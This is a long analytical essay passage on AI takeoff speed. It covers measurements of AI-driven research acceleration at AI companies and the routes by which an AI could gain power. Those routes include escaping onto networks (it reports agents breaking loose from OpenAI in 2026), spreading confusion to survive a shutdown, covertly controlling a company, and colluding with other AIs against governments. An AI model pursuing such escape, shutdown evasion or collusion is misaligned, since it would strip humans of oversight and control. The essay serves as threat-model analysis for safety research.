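Even with these fairly optimistic values, a takeoff within hours is unlikely. If superintelligence required ten years of software progress at the starting speed, reaching it would take at least 114 days with an elasticity of 0.83. Reaching it in 12 hours would require a speed-up of about 7,300-fold and an elasticity above 0.92. An elasticity that high is within Davidson's range, but the calculation also assumes unlimited labour and ignores that ideas get harder to find.

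### Which limits would have to give way

A takeoff of months does not require rounds of hours or days, since a few large improvements might be enough. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. For a takeoff of weeks, either pretraining would have to take days instead of months, or improvements without pretraining would have to be much larger than Ord expects.

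For many rounds to fit into a takeoff lasting hours, almost every limit would have to be overcome at once, because one essential step that took a day would make each round last at least a day. AI would have to keep improving through changes to tools and prompts or very short fine-tuning runs, without the gains running out. Experiments lasting minutes would have to predict what happens at full scale, and automatic tests would have to catch harmful changes just as quickly. The AI could not wait for new chips or for results from the physical world.

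One huge improvement could avoid most of these limits. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, for example, Sable's 16-hour leap requires spare hardware and an extraordinary discovery, but no series of ever shorter rounds. An entire takeoff within hours is therefore more plausible through one such discovery than through ordinary research done very fast.

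## What measurements inside AI companies show

For a long time, outsiders had to judge the feedback loop from published models and company announcements. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their own figures. All these measurements come from a period when people still direct most of the research.

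### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

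The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR knew when most Anthropic employees got access to each unreleased model, so it could put those models on the same timeline as public ones. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is larger than the interval. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models already solve most of the problems in many of the tests, so the newest scores depend on a shrinking number of hard problems.

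When METR included models from all developers, the rise was only 1.4 times as fast as before. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so that Anthropic's models look weaker in the comparison than they are. In that case, 1.4 would be a poor guide to what happened at Anthropic.

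The increase might also be partly a single jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new class of model above its Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts, dprkay (2026) redrew the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit quite well. This matters because a company can get a jump by paying once for a larger model, while a steeper slope needs a continuing cause.

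| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's version, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 times after the jump |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The overall judgement in the last row also draws on evidence other than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

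### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

AI might help by making more experiments practical. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Research may also speed up less than the staff's own work,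 because someone who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run.

Counts of computer code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models still implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with this argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. By the third quarter, the figure for code was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If code were a good measure of research, Anthropic's progress should have sped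 up several times over within a few months, but METR found no speedup near that size.

The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic's speedup came from reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the pace of progress at OpenAI had also roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up at the time, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, so the same cause could have produced both speedups about a year apart.

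METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. The explanation also fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because the earlier trend would already include OpenAI's speed-up. However, METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

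Readers cannot check how well the internal data support that view. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

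METR disclosed further problems. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither is a particular reason to think the estimate is too high or too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they expected to.

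Anthropic's estimate was similar. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

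### Tasks that AI completes or leads

Another measure is how much of the work AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks that staff handed to AI agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

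These tasks are not a random sample of AI research, because the researchers chose what to delegate. They may have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement. Or they may have handed over harder tasks as agents got better, which would hide some of it.

Doubling the success rate also matters more for long projects than for short ones. Suppose a project consists of four such independent tasks and fails if any of them fails. An agent's chance of finishing the project alone then rises from 0.3% to 4.5%, or sixteenfold. If it succeeded at each task 90% of the time, that chance would be 66%. An agent could therefore go from almost never finishing such projects to usually finishing them while its success rate on single tasks rose quite smoothly. For now, people have to check and fix most projects of this length.

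Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that the share of the company's research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be distorted if they misjudged who was leading a project. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the work's value. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

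Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and two data points are too few to determine it. If the share started at 1% and keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 90% around the end of 2027. If it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points, it reaches 90% in February 2027. If the last tasks are much harder than the first, reaching 90% could take far longer than in either case.

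### Choosing which experiments to run

AI could write all of a company's code and still depend on people to decide what was worth trying. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests this judgement separately from coding skill, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so a model cannot do better just by being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each task as the comparison.

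Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts. The best model's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that the best model that month was about a quarter as efficient as those experts.

This is important evidence about the compute bottleneck, because if scarce chips limit how many experiments a company can run, an AI that learns as much from 100 experiments as people learn from 230 partly makes up for the shortage. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a test has to use problems that people can finish and score. Recruited experts may also do worse on an unfamiliar task than on a project they have worked on for a year.

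METR's results on judgement are less favourable to AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

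The two sets of results are compatible. An experiment in *TasteVal* eventually produces a number that shows whether the idea worked, but a new evaluation is useful only if it measures something worth knowing, and nobody can check that automatically. AI may therefore already be good at finding the fastest way to reach a given research goal while remaining poor at choosing the goal. How much this would slow AI research depends on how often researchers need a new goal. A company that only wants to make training cheaper may not need one for some time.

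### A sudden change in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about seven months as it did in the previous four years.

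This change may have a fairly ordinary explanation, even though its size looks like a strong sign of feedback. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its earlier training runs had used. Combining the accumulated research with the extra computing power would make loss fall rapidly, even if people had done all the research. gw does not claim to know this is right, but considers it the hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat.

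If a backlog is responsible, loss should soon start falling more slowly again, since a company can use up a backlog only once. If AI is responsible, the fast decline should continue or speed up. Models from 2027 will be much better evidence than the few from 2026.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not reflect what models later learn from reinforcement learning. The ECI and METR's capability index do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. For example, a new base model might predict text much better than its predecessor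 but gain less from reasoning at length, so its final scores would stay on the old trend.

The capability index began to rise faster at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining changed abruptly in early 2026, but there has been no visible abrupt change in general ability so far. The loss data therefore do not simply confirm METR's result for Anthropic.

### From a doubling to a forecast for 2027

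The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, which makes a speed-up of about 1.7. METR would also have found it unsurprising if progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, which would put AI's speed-up at about 1.2 or 2.6.

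A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Davidson and Houlden assumed that half of AI progress comes from software and half from computing power. On that assumption, if AI speeds up only software, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast. If researchers also duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ in the standard equation is 0.6, the company needs 4.3 times as much research labour, even with enough chips for every experiment. That is close to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, which Cunningham and colleagues had considered very likely too high. Either the engineers' estimate was more accurate than it seemed, or METR's figure overstates how much AI speeds up progress.

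The result surprised the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, its members had published forecasts from their model, each using their own assumptions. Even in the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, the chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

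In the median simulation among those that matched METR's result, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. The original model probably gave the speed-up such a low chance partly because few of its simulations had AI reaching that level so soon. The model may also have underestimated how much AI speeds up research once it can do almost all of a company's coding.

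Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when the first SAR, an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, would arrive.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in choosing experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
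| Assume that each ECI point keeps speeding up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, the milestone after SAR, will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's internal figures. The last method also assumes the 1.7 is correct. If a result was very unlikely under a model and the measurement is uncertain, the true value is probably somewhat closer to the model's prediction. The model may be wrong, but then its median of February 2027 is also unreliable. Lifland and colleagues' final forecast is later than that median. When they also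 required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the simulations gave later dates, because the speed-up then grew more slowly than in most of the simulations they had kept.

The straight-line method doesn't assume that AI progress will accelerate any further, so someone who thinks Anthropic's doubling was a one-off could still expect a SAR in 2027. The forecast does assume that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the rest of research.

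Another forecaster, Bodkin, has a model that divides the path to TED-AI into stages. Its forecast depends heavily on how fast AI's judgement on hard-to-check work improves. If it improves slowly, the model puts TED-AI in February 2029, more than a year later than the dates to which Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds. *TasteVal* supports the faster forecast, while the useless evaluations in METR's tests support the slower one. Even the slower forecast puts TED-AI only a little over two years away.

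### What a doubling shows

If METR is right about AI's share, better AI is already causing AI to improve faster. Davidson treats this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require this feedback loop to keep accelerating on a fixed amount of computing power, but Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period METR studied.

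An average over one year cannot show whether acceleration will continue. The next table gives three invented cases, with speed measured as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, made in one calendar year. In all three, the first year brings two years' worth of progress.

| Case | Speed at the start | Speed after one year | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives research a single boost | 2 | 2 | 2 years |
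| AI keeps speeding up research | 1 | 3.5 | 7 years |
| AI helps a lot at first, but ideas get harder to find | 3 | 1 | 1 year |

Because there are few models and their scores are uncertain, a straight line might fit the first year of each case fairly well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against the third case, but Anthropic redacted the details.

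A takeoff of weeks would require much faster progress. To fit ten years of earlier progress into four weeks, AI would have to improve 130 times as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues' figures for the speed-up due to AI rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, which implies that it doubles about once a year. At that rate, the speed-up would take more than six years to reach 130. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, it would take less than two years. The measurements so far don't show which pattern the speed-up is following, and almost all of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about this.

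Several readings from inside a company would be more informative than another average:

- **Speed at constant compute.** If each new model made progress faster than the last, even after subtracting the effect of extra chips, this would be direct evidence that the loop sustains itself.
- **Progress without the newest AI.** A company could withdraw its best model from randomly chosen teams for a few months. If METR is right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old speed instead of 2. Teams that had come to rely on AI might do worse than that at first.
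- **Time between generations.** gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If intervals like this shrank to weeks and each new model were still much better, a very fast takeoff would be much more plausible.
- **A complete round without people.** Agents would have to choose the experiments, train a successor and test it on their own, and the successor would then have to be better at doing the same.

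## From capability in a data centre to power over the world

An AI that carried out complete rounds of research without people would still be a program running on one company's chips. To gain more power over events than all of humanity, it would have to change things outside the data centre. It could act through computer networks, influence people and institutions, invent new physical technology, or build up an industry that needs no human workers. Some of these routes are much faster than others, since a program can spread in minutes but a power station takes years to build.

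### Acting through computer networks

Networks are the fastest route because people have already built the machines and connected them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could copy itself within minutes, according to Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

The real escapes of 2026 took longer. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet. Their activity there surged in June, and in July they hacked other companies. OpenAI did not start to explain this publicly until the end of July. These agents were nowhere near superintelligent, so the two months they spent loose are a poor guide to how fast a much more capable system would move.

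One limit is that each copy needs chips to run on. In the earlier example of a hardware overhang, the cluster that trained a model could run about a million copies of it. A billion copies would need a thousand such clusters, or software a thousand times as efficient.

The other limit is that many of the most important machines are not on any network. As a US Army company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

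### Influencing people and institutions

An AI that cannot operate a helicopter might still influence people who can. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano described this route in his Toronto lectures. An AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government then tried to shut the AI down, the AI could spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the problem, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

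This route can work only as fast as people respond. An AI could talk to millions of people at once, but each of them would still need time to listen, argue and decide. Steckler points out that to make an army stand down, an AI would need political or military leaders to give the order and their subordinates to obey it.

However, creating doubt is easier than winning obedience. To survive an attempted shutdown, an AI would only have to keep enough officials undecided until it had copied itself elsewhere, which might take a few days. Christiano described a case in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in just a few months, but that timescale is for the AI's abilities, not its campaign of influence.

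### Christiano's scenario

Christiano described a scenario that combines these two routes in his November interview with Patel. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines it. A swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain, but thought all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

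Most of those months would pass before the takeover began, while AI was still becoming capable enough, so the period is a poor guide to how long the takeover itself would last. It is also too short to build a new industrial base, so the AI in this scenario would have to use existing machines and institutions.

Steckler's objections apply to the last step. He considers three ways an AI might overcome a military: seizing its weapons, building its own, or convincing it not to fight. Seizing the weapons would be easiest if the military had already handed them over to AI, as some takeover stories assume. But the US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and it replaces equipment very slowly. Its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Even the drones it calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them. Steckler accepts that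 an AI could overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them.

This is a strong argument against an AI capturing the US arsenal within a year, but a weaker one against the third way, because old equipment does not protect an army from confused or frightened leaders. An AI that controlled payments, communications and electricity could do a country terrible damage without controlling any of its weapons. Whether the government would give in depends on politics, and we cannot predict it from military inventories or measurements of AI.

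The scenario also becomes easier if every military comes to rely on AI, as Cotra expects in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). If Steckler is right about procurement, this will take many years in the United States. Smaller or more desperate armies might adopt it faster.

### Inventing new physical technology

An AI might avoid fighting existing armies by inventing something they could not resist. In Cotra's fast version of takeoff, centuries of invention fit into months, weeks or even days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

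These estimates differ by a factor of 260. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the old pace, and two centuries in four weeks is 2,600 times. Much of the difference depends on how much experiments slow progress. The Forethought paper predicts the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, where researchers can reason or simulate, and less in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

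Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need surprisingly few experiments. As Kraus summarises their argument, it would simulate biochemistry on computers, learn all it could from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin for error to work despite the remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could save a lot of time, but doubts that they would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

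How long an invention takes depends on how many experiments must be done one after another. If it takes twenty and each lasts three days, the invention takes two months however fast the AI thinks. With five, it takes about two weeks. An AI would have some choice about which technology to pursue, so it would only need to find one that was powerful and required little testing. Nobody knows whether such a technology exists, and anyone who confidently forecasts that an AI would gain power over the world within weeks has to assume that one does.

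### Building an industry without human labour

The slowest route is also the one that would make an AI independent of people. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work, starting from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In today's economy, extra machines are of little use without extra workers. If factories could make robots to replace those workers, the economy could produce all of its own inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

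Binder estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The main reason is that robots would make it worthwhile to reinvest far more of what the economy produces. For example, a $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. People now consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

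This growth would start slowly, because the world has few useful robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Binder deliberately assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so growth could be faster than these estimates.

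Forethought's researchers expect growth to speed up as the technology changes. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases and discuss whether the economy could eventually double every week. An earlier Forethought essay, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), gives rough figures for each phase.

| Phase | Growth in physical output |
|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | About tenfold within a few years |
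| Robot factories build more robot factories | Doubles about once a year |
| Tiny machines build things atom by atom | Doubles every few days or weeks |

Output that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, while output that doubles every week does so in ten weeks, if there are enough raw materials and energy. Some bacteria double in less than an hour, so fast self-replication is physically possible, but nobody has built a general-purpose factory that copies itself nearly that fast. The last phase therefore depends on the same radical inventions as the previous route, and an AI that had to go through the first two phases would need years.

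Robot production today is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that it doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise with demand, but output cannot grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open.

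### How much would an AI have to build first?

In their Asterisk debate, Cotra expected AI to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate was fifty years.

Lee has found from reporting on robots that they take longer to spread than anyone expects. Six years earlier he had seen small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but they are still not everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots also have a long way to go in dexterity, energy use and repair costs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, for example, can't replace a worker. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI would quickly make existing designs more useful.

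They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody writes down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because chip production is so profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

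The number of robot bodies an AI would need is easier to estimate. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. Suppose an AI had to replace 20 million of them with one humanoid robot each. At 500,000 robots a year, this would take 40 years. If production doubled every year from that level, it would take between five and six years. Robots can work through the night and specialised machines could do many of the jobs, so the AI might need far fewer humanoids. Even so, it is hard to see how it could replace all these workers in weeks without radically new technology.

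However, an AI needs all these robots only if it does without human workers. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and followed instructions from earpieces. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people would not put up with it, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers. Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, since it might be able to bribe or coerce that many.

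Lee's larger number is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the workers would not have to know whom they were working for. Miners and electricians already keep data centres running without having a say in what the computers do. An AI that secretly controlled a large company could keep paying the company's employees and suppliers as before. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs could be dangerous without being smarter than people, since they might come to outnumber people and control more resources.

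Lee and Steckler have good reasons to expect that an AI could not quickly replace human labour or defeat armies, but their evidence does not rule out a quick takeover that relies on human cooperation. As long as the AI needed millions of workers, people could still stop it by refusing to work, if they understood what was happening and could agree to act. The AI would become much harder to remove once it had its own industry, which would probably take years to build.

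### What a six-month lead is worth

Even a system that could have more power over events than all of humanity might have rivals. In June 2026, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. A lead of a few months has not been much of an advantage so far, but it could become a far greater one if AI research sped up.

Suppose two developers are six months apart, and that each one's AI research becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. In the six months after the leader reaches that level, it makes progress that would have taken five years at the old pace, while its rival makes six months' worth. The rival then reaches the same level and speeds up too. It is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown from six months of old-pace progress to five years.

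The next table also includes a rival that steals the leader's newest model after three months and starts using it a month later. This rival is assumed to have as many chips as the leader. The figures show how far each developer is beyond the level at which research speeds up, measured in years of progress at the old pace. A negative figure means the developer has not reached that level.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival without theft | Rival with the stolen model |
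|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 9.2 |

Without theft, the gap stays at five years as long as both developers keep the tenfold pace. If the leader's research sped up to a hundredfold pace after six months, and the rival's did the same six months later, the gap would reach 50 years by the end of the first year.

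Five years of AI progress is not the same as five years of progress in weapons. Cotra thinks a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it led to a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but that requires fast invention. A lead in industry would be a much smaller advantage. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A six-month head start means only 1.4 times, so a rival that began with twice as many factories would still be ahead. This is why Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one.

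A six-month lead is therefore most likely to be decisive if its holder can turn it into power in less than six months, through networks, influence or a radical new technology.

### Slow takeoffs and decisive leads

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that one project could dominate even in a more gradual takeoff, which many people assume would prevent this. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to impose its will on everyone else.

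He argued from history that countries with technology a few decades ahead of their opponents' have often had an overwhelming military advantage, even though the technology itself improved gradually. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 30 years becomes a lead of between four months and three years. Leads of a few months are common among AI companies today.

The argument fails if followers also catch up 10 to 100 times faster. During the Industrial Revolution, countries caught up by buying machines, hiring foreign engineers and copying designs. AI might speed up copying as much as invention. If Hanson is right that most useful insights come from the wider economy, no project could stay far ahead of that economy for long. But a company can stop selling its best system and use it only for its own research. Rivals then couldn't buy or study the system, so they would have to steal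 it or discover the same methods themselves.

### Theft and close followers

Theft would be the quickest way to catch up. Christiano thinks very powerful AI systems, or the techniques for building them, would probably leak if a company delayed their release for safety reasons. Patel summarises his fear as China stealing a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. In the worked example, theft cuts the final gap from five years of progress to ten months.

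In that calculation, the thief has as many chips as the leader. If it had fewer and its research ran at only five times the old pace, it would be more than four years behind by the end of the twelve months. A stolen model also goes out of date quickly when the original is improving at ten times the old pace, so the thief would have to keep stealing or do equally good research.

Today the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones. The lag is short enough that no developer now has a decisive lead in publicly known models. It is weaker evidence about the future, because in the worked example a lag of some months turns into five years. Outsiders also can't compare models that companies keep to themselves.

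More rivals would not necessarily make people safer. Christiano thinks one of the most likely paths to an extremely bad situation is that an adversary gets important technology before the United States decides that further development is unsafe. Although theft would make it less likely that one system outran all the others, it would also raise the chance that several developers built systems they could not control.

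### People with AI of their own

Kraus points out that there could be billions of other highly capable AI agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. People could defend themselves by using these agents to find security holes, check for fraud or watch a more powerful AI for signs of plotting. The relevant comparison would then be between the new system and people equipped with the next best AI.

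How much this helps depends on how far the defenders' AI is behind the leading system. Measured at the old pace of progress, an AI that is a few weeks behind may notice most of what the leading system does, but one that is five years behind may notice very little. Cotra, using Anthropic's model as her example of the leading AI, fears that in that case "we might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." One of her proposals is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that everyone else has the same tools.

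The defenders' AI would also have to stay on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would not know how to control any of these systems, so the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Cotra considers a scenario in which the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries have different goals but still work together against both governments. Kraus answers that aligning AI may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. A few honest systems could be enough to expose a plot, if people believed them.

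Governments are another obstacle, at least for people who want to use AI to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving an AI company's leader alone account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures are largely gut estimates. They assume that the company's rise is slow enough for the government to notice, and they do not cover an AI that pursues its own aims.

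### When many copies count as one system

A takeover by one AI would almost certainly involve very many copies. Whether they count as one system depends on their goals. If half a million copies of a model negotiate for buyers and another half a million negotiate for sellers, the model is widely used but does not steer prices in either direction. But if all million would sacrifice their customers' interests for the same hidden goal, it makes sense to measure their power to steer events together.

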